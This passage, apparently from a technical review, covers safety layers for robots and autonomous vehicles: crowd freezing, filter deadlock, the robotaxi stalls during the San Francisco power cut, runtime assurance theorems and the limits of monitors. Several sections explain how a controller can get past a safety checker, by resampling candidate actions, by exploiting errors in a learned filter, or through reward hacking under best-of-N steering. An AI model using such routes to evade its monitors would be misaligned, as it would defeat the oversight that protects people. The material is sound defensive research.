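Part of the cause lies in how planners predict people. Many of them predict each person separately, without allowing for how that person will react to the robot. A simple predictor assumes that people keep their current velocity, apart from some random changes. Let the matrix Σ describe the uncertainty about someone's position and velocity, let A be the matrix that moves the prediction forward by one step, and let W be the uncertainty that each step adds. Without new measurements, the uncertainty after the next step is

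AΣAᵀ + W,

so it keeps growing the further ahead the planner looks.

Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, one 1 metre from the left wall and the other 3 metres from it. The planner keeps the robot's centre at least 0.5 metres from each person, plus 0.5 metres for every second it looks ahead. Each person therefore blocks a strip 1 + t metres wide when the planner looks t seconds ahead. At t = 0, the strips cover half the corridor and leave a 1-metre gap between them. At t = 1, they cover all of it. If the robot needs more than one second to reach the people, the planner finds no way past, although the real gap may still be a metre wide.

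Uncertainty about people's paths makes freezing worse, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better prediction alone would not prevent it. Suppose the planner knows everyone's future path exactly, so that the clearance stays at 0.5 metres. Four people walking abreast, a metre apart, still block the whole corridor. If the planner treats people's paths as fixed, each extra person takes up floor space and never frees any, so the best remaining path can never improve.

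People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. The four walkers would probably turn their shoulders or move closer together when they saw the robot coming, but predicting each person's path separately doesn't account for this.

### Predicting that people will make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict all the paths together. Let f_R be the robot's path, f₁ to f_n the paths of the n people nearby, and z the measurements so far. The joint probability is

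p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(f_R | z) · p(f₁ | z) ⋯ p(f_n | z),

where Z scales the total probability to one. The factors on the right are the old separate predictions. The new factor, ψ, multiplies together a term for every pair of bodies at every time step:

1 − αe^(−d²/2h²).

Here d is the distance between the pair, α sets the strength of the penalty for closeness, and h sets its range. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, the term is 0.01 when two bodies coincide, 0.87 when they are a metre apart and almost 1 at two metres. Combinations of paths that include a near-collision are therefore very improbable. In the most probable combination, the people and the robot all bend their paths a little. The robot takes the next step of its path in that combination, measures again and repeats the calculation.

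Trautman considered a simpler model, in which people always give way to whatever path the robot picks. He rejected it because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

### The cafeteria trials

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a California Institute of Technology cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a wheeled robot wearing a sun hat, with a tablet for a face, completed 488 of roughly 800 attempted runs. On each run it had to travel 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers. Signs on the doors warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave.

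An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it, and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions, several possible destinations per person | 126 | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
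| Joint prediction, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner with separate predictions tried to creep along the walls to avoid people, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely. Its 63% is too far above the other two figures to be due to chance. The difference between 28% and 19% could be due to chance, so the trials support joint prediction much more strongly than they support modelling destinations.

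Trautman and colleagues also tested a reactive planner, the closest of their methods to a safety layer. Ten times a second, it predicted where people would be half a second later, the time the robot needed to stop from full speed. It then chose the fastest speed, up to 0.3 metres per second, at which a collision was unlikely. It had no unsafe runs. But when crowd density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, or 11 people in the test area, the robot stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. This planner could only drive straight ahead, so one that could also steer might have done better.

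People also found a stationary robot hard to interpret, because it might have been waiting for them or switched off. With joint prediction, a blocked robot turned on the spot while it looked for an opening. One customer noticed this and kept moving round to stay in front of it.

The operator's presence probably affected the crowd in these trials. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the autonomous planners that kept trying to move failed consistently. Six people steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density, but the researchers counted those runs as safe by definition.

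A later method, *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), predicts the area where the robot would freeze or get in people's way and steers around it. The paper reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenes.

There is still a trade-off between speed and comfort. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, asked pedestrians to rate two methods that steer a robot with virtual forces pushing it away from people. Pedestrians found the method that also used the time to collision more comfortable, but it was slower. They rated both methods below a robot under human remote control, apparently because the autonomous robot moved less smoothly.

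### Whether a robot may rely on people to yield

If a robot's plan depends on people making room, its safety depends on strangers, and a small child or someone reading a phone may not move. Trautman answers that as the robot approaches someone who isn't yielding, measurements eventually outweigh the model's initial prediction, and the robot goes round. This is reasonable, but it needs time and space, and even the best planner needed an emergency stop in about one run in five.

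A better answer is to put the cooperative prediction in the upper controller and keep a layer beneath it that assumes nobody will yield. That layer should act as late as it safely can, as Auto GCAS does. If the cafeteria robot braked evenly from 0.3 metres per second over half a second, it would travel 7.5 centimetres. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 80 centimetres in that time, so the layer would have to act when they were almost 90 centimetres away.

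At one person per square metre, people are typically about a metre apart, so even a layer that acts this late would often stop the robot for someone who was about to step aside. Slowing the robot would hardly help, because most of the distance it needs comes from the person's movement. Halving the braking time would roughly halve that distance. The layer guarantees only that the robot has stopped before anyone touches it, so people can still walk into a stationary robot.

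### Deadlock in safety filters

A robot can freeze even when the only obstacle is a wall. A barrier filter lets the robot slide along the wall if the policy's command points at it diagonally, but if the command points straight at the wall, the closest permitted command at the edge of the safe set is to stand still.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, define deadlock as a state in which the filter's output is zero although the policy's command isn't. They prove that two filtered robots always deadlock if they meet head-on and each robot's goal is behind the other on the same line. This happens however strongly each controller pulls towards its goal, even if one pulls harder than the other. In an experiment, three small robots all got stuck and someone had to free them by hand.

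A single obstacle can have the same effect, though the robot may escape more easily. Suppose a robot heads for a goal at the origin with velocity −x, where x is its position in metres, and a round obstacle of radius 1 metre has its centre 3 metres to the right of the goal. At the point on the obstacle furthest from the goal, the command aims straight at the obstacle's centre, so the filter stops the robot. If the robot is at a small angle θ round the circle from that point, it slides along the edge at the rate

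θ̇ = 3 sin θ.

A deviation of 0.01 radians doubles about every 0.23 seconds, so the robot gets free in about two seconds. It stays trapped only if it is perfectly aligned, and real sensors and wheels are rarely that exact.

Other resting points do trap robots. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show that the unwanted resting points always lie on the edge of the safe set. For a plant with two state variables and a bounded unsafe region, their number is odd, so there is at least one. In that case, there is one more unstable point, like the one in the example, than there are points that attract the plant from nearby states. With three resting points, one is therefore a trap, and a robot nudged slightly away from it will drift back.

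The positions of these points don't depend on the barrier function h or the constant γ, provided the safe set stays the same. Adjusting γ therefore changes how the robot approaches a trap but doesn't remove it. Changing the policy can help, but Mestres and colleagues found an obstacle shape that leaves a trap for every stabilising controller.

### Partial remedies for deadlock

The simplest remedy is to add small random movements to the commands. These free a robot from an unstable resting point, but Grover and colleagues warn that the deadlock can recur. They used the geometry of the stuck positions to design an algorithm that provably gets the robots out of deadlock, and tested it on groups of two and three robots.

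Another approach is to change the optimisation. For filters that combine a barrier with a Lyapunov function, *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives parameter choices that remove the unwanted resting points or confine them to a small area around the goal. For linear plants with a single flat boundary, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) derives conditions for predicting whether the filtered plant will always reach its goal, may get stuck, or may run away without limit. Engineers can use these conditions to design a suitable controller in advance. The general case remains an open problem.

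Robots that block each other need some way to decide who goes first. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, let a central computer make this decision using preferences. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, the quantity that the computer minimises includes the term

u_m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂),

where u_m is the maximum deceleration, a negative number, and the q values are the designer's preferences. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the computer can reduce this term by making u₁ smaller than u₂, so robot 1 tends to give way. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that their method excludes deadlock under stated conditions. They have tested it only in simulation, with robots on fixed straight corridors.

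Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, do without a central computer or any communication. Each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed. A variable z records its tendency to speed up, when positive, or slow down, when negative. If the robots are tied, small differences between their z values change at a rate proportional to

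(−ρ + uλ)z,

where ρ is the rate at which the tendency fades, u is a gain, and λ measures how strongly a change in speed feeds back into the robots' estimates of who will arrive first. As a conflict becomes urgent, λ rises. Once uλ exceeds ρ, the tie becomes unstable, and a tiny difference in arrival times grows until the robots have a clear order.

Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the robots never collide and that every conflict clears in finite time, for groups of any size. They also ran the method on physical robots. But the proof requires every robot to run the controller, so it doesn't cover pedestrians. It also excludes head-on meetings, where Grover and colleagues proved that deadlock is certain. In those meetings, the robots have to plan new paths.

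### Robots that make contact on purpose

In a very dense crowd there may be no path without contact, and a robot that refuses all contact then can't move. Morgenstein, Jiao and Sentis (2023), in *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds*, argue that freezing may do more harm than a gentle collision, because people can trip over a robot that stops suddenly. Paez-Granados, Gupta and Billard (2022), in *Unfreezing Social Navigation*, make the same argument and propose a soft bumper that senses contact and lets the robot slide past the person. The claim is plausible, but Morgenstein and colleagues give no figures for how often people fall over stopped robots.

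Morgenstein and colleagues trained a neural network to follow a rough path while disturbing people as little as possible. They measured disturbance as the contact force divided by 130 newtons, the pain threshold they took for the lower leg from ISO/TS 15066. In 360 simulated trials, they counted a run as a success if the force never exceeded that threshold:

| People per square metre | Success | Average time (seconds) |
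|---|---|---|
| below 1.0 | 96% | 11.3 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 13.3 |
| above 1.0 | 73% | 16.3 |

Some of the densest crowds left no safe path, so the robot also counted as succeeding there if it stopped without pressing too hard. Even so, the failures in the densest crowds amount to roughly one painful contact per minute of operation. Some happened because the camera couldn't see feet within 25 centimetres of the robot, and others because the motors couldn't stop it in time. Tests on a real robot were planned but not yet done.

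These results don't support using the network as a safety layer. Deliberate contact would be easier to justify for a robot, such as a robot vacuum, whose mass, speed and motor strength physically limit the force of contact.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them.

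Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker does not drive the car but sends advice, after which the car normally proceeds. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

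Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday evening, Fortune reports. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the company may have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if its software treats each car independently.

These stops came from the driving software's rules for uncertain situations, not from a low-level reflex, but they relied on the same assumption that waiting is safe. That is usually true for one car at one dark signal, but the power cut put many cars in that position at once, all dependent on the same remote staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes. Similarly, in the Iberian blackout, disconnecting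 was safe for any one solar plant but not for all of them together.

Waymo says it set its confirmation rules early in its deployment, out of caution, and is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but a person will check fewer crossings. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that this is safe. Even if none led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as one in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence.

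Changing where the cars wait would be less risky. A car parked at the kerb can wait an hour for advice without blocking anyone, but Waymo sent its fleet to the kerb only after the streets had jammed. A car that is unsure about a junction could pull over before entering it, provided it can still steer and there is somewhere to park.

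## Whether the guarantee holds however capable the controller above

Much of the appeal of Simplex is that engineers can replace the upper controller without redoing the safety argument. This matters most for learned controllers, which change too often for anyone to recertify the whole machine each time. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes using a learned filter, unchanged, beneath a person steering a robot by remote control and then beneath two learned policies, one weak and one strong.

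Wan, Xie and colleagues, in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is justified. They allow for the most capable controller imaginable, with access to the plant's exact state and the ability to retry after every rejection. Their work is purely theoretical, but they warn against a common practice.

### How retrying defeats a reliable test

Suppose a layer tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits 5% of the dangerous ones. Many learned controllers propose another action after a rejection, or generate many candidates and carry out one that passes. If every candidate is dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k candidates gets through is

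1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

This is 0.40 for 10 candidates and 0.92 for 50. The controller only has to keep proposing different actions, even if none are chosen to defeat the test.

The result depends on how the errors are related. If one faulty reading causes all of them, the test admits every candidate or none, and the probability of a wrong admission stays at 5%. If the errors never coincide, their probabilities add up, and 20 candidates make a wrong admission certain. An engineer who has only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

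*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version of this effect in simulation. The robot policy π0.5 generated up to 75 candidate movements at each decision, and a checker simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the checker, such as misplacing objects by around 10 centimetres. In one analysis, they discarded every candidate the checker predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the best progress score from the rest. Across the same set of decisions, this rule chose a dangerous movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75.

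The main experiment used a rule that weighed safety against progress, and covered 60 combinations of task and difficulty:

| Candidates | Checker | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 | with added errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 | perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% |

More candidates therefore helped on average even with a faulty checker, but violations fell by only about a fifth as much as with a perfect one. On some tasks, extra candidates increased violations. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of runs with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and Khattar and colleagues chose the task because it showed the effect clearly.

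Programs that write code have the same problem when they keep trying until the code passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that further attempts don't make the tests better at rejecting wrong code. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. Some checkers can handle more attempts than others. *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that an earlier method of scoring robot actions did worse with more than 8 candidates, while its own method did not decline with up to 64.

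### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this problem by making one claim about all the actions together. Before the controller chooses, the layer computes a set of permitted actions. An action is viable if it keeps the plant safe and leaves the fallback controller able to take over. The layer fails if the set contains even one action that isn't viable, and engineers have to limit the probability of this. If that probability is 5%, it stays at 5% however many actions the controller considers.

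The filtered robot may approach a wall at no more than d metres per second when it is d metres away. Its sensor might put the distance between 0.45 and 0.55 metres, with such intervals containing the true distance 95% of the time. If the layer permits every speed up to 0.45 metres per second, all of those speeds are safe whenever the interval is right, and the number of them the controller proposes doesn't affect whether it is right. An engineer who instead tested 50 actions separately would have to cut each test's error rate to 0.1% to be sure of the same 5% overall error rate, and tests that strict would reject many more safe actions.

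The permitted set protects the plant only if the system follows what Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass rule. Under this rule, the machine carries out a proposed action only if that action is in the set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The controller has no other route to the motors and can't enlarge the set. A layer that skipped its check whenever the controller reported high confidence would break the rule, because a bad controller could avoid every check by always reporting high confidence.

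Under these conditions, retrying is harmless and can be useful. In simulations of Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues gave a planner the position of an obstacle it had missed and let it revise its route before the safety layer braked. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

### What the theorem proves

Let Bₜ be the event that the set at step t contains an action that isn't viable. Wan and colleagues prove two results:

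- Admission: for the worst possible controller, the probability of carrying out a non-viable proposal at step t equals the probability of Bₜ.
- Harm: if the probability of Bₜ is at most αₜ whatever the controller did earlier, then over T steps

P(harm) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Here η is the probability that the engineers' advance safety case doesn't hold, for example because the fallback controller doesn't work as they assumed. The bound is the same for every controller, even if someone replaces the controller during the run.

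The admission result holds because any proposal the machine carries out is in the set, so if that proposal isn't viable, Bₜ has happened. Conversely, a controller with full information could pick a non-viable action whenever the set contained one, so in the worst case the two events coincide.

To prove the harm result, suppose that every set is sound and the safety case holds. At each step, the machine then either carries out a viable action or switches to a fallback that works, so no harm occurs. Harm therefore requires at least one unsound set or a failure of the safety case, and its probability can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of these failures.

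In the admission result, limiting the probability of Bₜ is both necessary and sufficient for stopping every possible controller from getting a non-viable action through. In the harm result, sound sets and a valid safety case are sufficient for safety but not necessary, because an action that engineers can't certify may still do no damage.

The sum can grow quickly. A layer that decides 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so a one-in-a-million risk at each decision gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the risk per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore prefer intervals that hold for the whole run with a stated probability. A fixed calculation that then turns the intervals into permitted actions adds no further risk.

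The theorem assumes that η covers every possible controller. Engineers have to show that it does, and this is much of the difficulty.

### When two states look alike

To compute a useful set, the layer needs sensors that can distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. A robot vacuum's cliff sensor, for example, may detect very little reflected infrared light at both a dark rug and the top of a staircase, although driving forward is dangerous only at the stairs.

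Wan and colleagues' second theorem limits how well any layer can handle such a pair. Let α be the probability that the layer's set contains a dangerous action at the stairs, and β the probability that the layer forbids driving forward on the rug. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two states' sensor data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the states give to any one event in the data. Then

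α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If α is 0.05, the layer permits driving forward at the stairs in at most 5% of cases. If δ is 0.1, its data on the rug can change that probability by at most 10 percentage points. β is therefore at least 0.85, and the robot can cross the rug at most 15% of the time.

A more capable upper controller doesn't change this limit. It might have a camera that identifies the rug correctly, but the layer could use that information only by relying on the controller to be right.

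Wan and colleagues show that, for one standard type of sensor model, the upper bound on δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If the bound is 0.1 for one measurement, the layer needs at least 81 measurements to reach a δ of 0.9, which would allow error rates of 5% in both states. More measurements don't help if the sensor can't distinguish the states at all.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by using the robot only on floors without stairs, or by having it turn away, which is safe in both states. However, a robot that turns away from everything doubtful may get stuck, as in the freezing robot problem.

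### Checkers that share the controller's perception

Using the upper controller's perception system is convenient, but the safety layer then misses whatever that system misses. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety cannot respond to a motorcycle that the car fails to detect.

Bansal and colleagues calculate how a shared fault weakens the guarantee. Suppose a faulty image-processing step has disabled the learned obstacle detector, and this leads to a dangerous decision with probability f₁ when nothing corrects it. A working, independent safety layer reduces that probability to zero. If the layer uses the same faulty step, and the fault spreads to it with probability f₃, the probability becomes f₁f₃, or 25% when both values are 0.5.

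Adding a second, separately trained neural network may not solve the problem, because it may be as complex as the first and just as hard to verify. It may also make the same mistakes. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), networks with different designs, trained on separate data to classify small images, still made errors with a correlation of about 0.6. If two networks each miss 1% of objects independently, they both miss the same object 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, they both miss it about 0.6% of the time, or sixty times as often.

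Gottschalk and colleagues could train the networks to make less correlated errors, but this made the individual networks worse. Using different sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to make the errors independent. The "sensors" in that test were only different views of the same three-dimensional digits, so a camera and a laser might do better.

Independence matters partly because it reduces the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million trials, engineers need about 300 million trials without a failure. If an accident requires two independent systems to fail together, each can fail as often as once in 10,000 trials. Engineers can show that with about 37,000 failure-free trials per system.

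On the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, the safety layer used only laser data, and the camera images went only to the neural network. This reduces errors shared by the layer and the network. It also allows simpler software in the layer, because a laser measures distance directly.

### A simpler way to detect obstacles

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, simplify the checker by giving it an easier task. To brake for an obstacle, a car needs the obstacle's position but not its identity, so the layer doesn't have to distinguish a lorry from a cow. It works as follows:

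1. A rotating laser scanner sends out a vertical stack of beams and measures the distance to whatever each beam hits.
2. Starting with the lowest beam, which should hit the ground, the software calculates the slope between each hit and the next.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the software marks an obstacle.
4. It compares these obstacles with the neural network's list. If one is missing and the car might hit it before it could stop, the layer brakes.

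Because the method is geometric, the researchers could prove which obstacles it must detect. With the scanner settings from one public driving dataset, it detects anything at least half a metre tall within 75 metres, provided the beams return properly and, at 75 metres, the obstacle is at least 17 centimetres wide.

The detection distance then sets a speed limit. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the deceleration and L the delay before braking, the highest safe speed is

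v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

The limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 mph, for a simulated car with a coarser scanner, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. That delay looks too short, because detection alone took up to 0.038 seconds in the researchers' measurements, but correcting it would lower the limit by only about 0.2 metres per second. In simulations below the limit, hiding the obstacle from the layer's copy of the network's list led to no more collisions than braking from the start.

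The researchers also tried the detector on real recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the software splitting one vehicle in two, which left no missed obstacles. This is a good result, but the same team designed the detector and judged the doubtful cases. Even if the observations were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as one in 2,500 at 95% confidence, and the evidence is weaker than that because many were repeated views of the same object.

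The guarantee is also narrow, with the same limits on moving obstacles as Synergistic Simplex. Haze can cut the scanner's range to a tenth, and dense fog to a hundredth. The proof covers separating obstacles from the ground but not the later steps of grouping points and removing noise. The layer can also be too cautious. In the later Synergistic Simplex experiments, a car under Perception Simplex completed 1 of 10 runs with an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, and 7 of 10 when the layer could also use lane markings from a neural network.

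Perception Simplex doesn't satisfy Wan and colleagues' conditions for an arbitrary controller, because it brakes only for obstacles missing from the network's list. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the network detects it, the layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. The designers chose this because hitting the deer may be safer than hitting another vehicle, and the simple layer can't make that judgement. The design therefore protects against missed obstacles but not against a controller that lists every obstacle and still drives into one.

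### Perfect filters and strong optimisers

In theory, a good enough safety layer keeps the system safe however capable the controller above it is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for controllers that learn by trial and error. The proof uses a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. A plant that starts in a safe state then stays safe whatever the controller learns to do. The best policy under the filter also performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy. The paper's simulations had no safety violations during training.

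The proof assumes a perfect filter, and learned filters fall short of that. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter for plants with many state variables and acknowledges that the trained filter only approximates the ideal one. Its theoretical result therefore gives no guarantee for the controller that actually runs.

A strong optimiser can exploit such an approximation. Suppose the layer's estimate of the highest safe speed is wrong by up to 10%, and is too high as often as too low. A controller that always drives at 80% of the permitted speed never exceeds the true limit. With the same errors in the layer, a controller that always drives at the permitted speed exceeds the true limit half the time. If it also learned where the estimate was too high, and chose those places to save time, it would exceed the limit even more often.

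The data used to train or test a safety layer may not show whether its guarantee holds under a more capable controller. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter trained mainly on the actions of a cautious safety policy. If the robot's task is to move a bag, that policy may never grasp the bag, so the training data would include few of the actions the task requires. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes a similar point about software that checks AI agents' emails and payments. If blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured on a fixed set of proposals may not predict how often harm will occur.

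These arguments are compatible, because Wan and colleagues' bound holds for every controller only if the values of αₜ and η do. Engineers can meet that condition by using worst-case limits. If a car's brakes can always slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared on the roads it uses, and its distance error never exceeds 10 centimetres, a stopping calculation that allows for both remains valid however capable the planner is.

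An error rate measured under one controller doesn't establish the guarantee for others, because another controller may reach the rare states where the layer is wrong. A learned filter supported only by such a measurement needs new tests whenever its controller changes. The tests should include an opponent that searches for failures, like the pilot who tried to break the X-62A's limits. Even then, a stronger controller may cause a failure that the opponent missed.

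## Harms that a reactive layer cannot detect

A safety layer can prevent only the harms that its designers specified. Suppose a layer enforces numerical limits on a household robot's speed, contact force and distance from people. The robot fries an egg, serves it, leaves the pan on the hot burner and returns to its charger. The kitchen may catch fire even though the robot stayed within all three limits.

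The statement premise failed here because nobody had listed a forgotten pan among the states to avoid. A designer could add that state to the list, but for some other requirements, there is no rule that a simple monitor could enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

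Schneider shows that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. It can't allow a bad start that later steps might correct, because the program might stop before reaching them. The rule it enforces also can't depend on comparing one run with another.

"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property, and its monitor needs only two states, before and after the first read. A monitor that can only halt the system can't enforce liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. For example, once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can block the seller from doing anything except providing it, but the seller can still do nothing.

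A reactive layer misses information leaks for a different reason. Suppose a robot closes the curtains in the evening only when the family is away, so a burglar can tell from the street when the house is empty. Closed curtains would reveal nothing if the robot closed them every night, so a monitor cannot detect the leak from a single evening. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the robot touch the curtains, but this would also forbid harmless behaviour.

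A layer that can only stop the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but stopping the program doesn't prevent the violation, since time keeps passing. The same applies to a rule that no pan may stay on a lit burner unattended for more than ten minutes. A layer that halts the robot at nine minutes leaves the pan on the lit burner. Something has to turn the burner off, and a timer in the stove would be more dependable than a robot, which may have a flat battery.

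### Monitors that edit actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as the shields for learned policies do. These monitors can enforce more security policies because they can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had happened, then release the series once it becomes acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

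For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a program must eventually run an audit if it takes any action. The monitor withholds all of the program's actions until the audit, then releases them. The rule is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program couldn't enforce it.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, in which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. They don't include the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might always open a new file before closing the previous one, so the monitor would never reach a point when all files were closed and it could release the actions. Editing monitors still check one run at a time, so they can't enforce a ban on information leaks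 exactly.

The method works only for actions that can be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, see how the program uses the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Most physical actions have the same problem. If a monitor delays a robot from pouring a glass of milk, the robot's camera will show an empty glass.

### Harm that depends on meaning

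A rule about the stove covers only one of thousands of similar hazards in a home. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. Lowering a phone into a bowl of water takes almost the same movement as lowering a potato into it. To forbid only the first, the layer must recognise both the phone and the water, and someone must have thought of the combination beforehand.

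Sometimes even knowing which objects are involved isn't enough to detect harm. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave the robot policy π0.5 ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation, with either a harmless or a harmful reason. It completed about 97% of runs with harmless reasons and 95 to 97% with harmful ones. The robot's task and surroundings were the same in both cases, so a layer that watched only the robot couldn't have told them apart. Programs that screen the text of instructions caught over 90% of requests that stated the harm bluntly. They caught at most 6% of those that only implied it, while people recognised 82%.

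Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand such dangers. In the first version, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), two models gave the desired answer to about 90% of questions based on hospital injury reports. The second version also tested whether models respected the limits of a particular robot body. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every leading model violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now out of date.

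The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026. It tests whether a reasoning model that directs a robot's movements refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. A laser scanner can do that too, and engineers can check it far more easily. The model is more useful for hazards that a scanner can't recognise.

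Zhu and colleagues tested whether models act safely and whether they answer questions correctly. They gave general-purpose models control of a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, while others became dangerous because of something in the scene, such as a laptop in the path of a drink. They also tested a protective system that checks the instruction, each proposed action, and each release of the gripper or pouring movement. At each check, a fast learned model scores safety from the camera images, and the system blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold.

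The table gives the percentage of runs that caused or risked harm, without and with this system.

| Model controlling the arm | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 → 1.4 | 38.5 → 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 → 12.7 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 23.1 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 → 5.8 | 15.4 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 76.9 → 38.5 |

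The checks clearly help, and they lengthened runs by less than 2% for the two models that Zhu and colleagues timed. But each result from the physical tests comes from only 13 runs, and seeing no harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate as high as about 21%. For GPT-6 Astra's 276 simulated runs, that upper limit is about 1%, or somewhat more because each task appeared three times. The protection also depends on the controller. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining harm from the weaker models partly to unsafe proposals that passed the checks, so the system doesn't guarantee a limit on the harm an arbitrary controller could cause.

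The system might not save the frying pan either. It would check when the gripper lets go of the handle, but letting go of a pan on a stove is normal in cooking. The danger comes later, when the robot fails to return.

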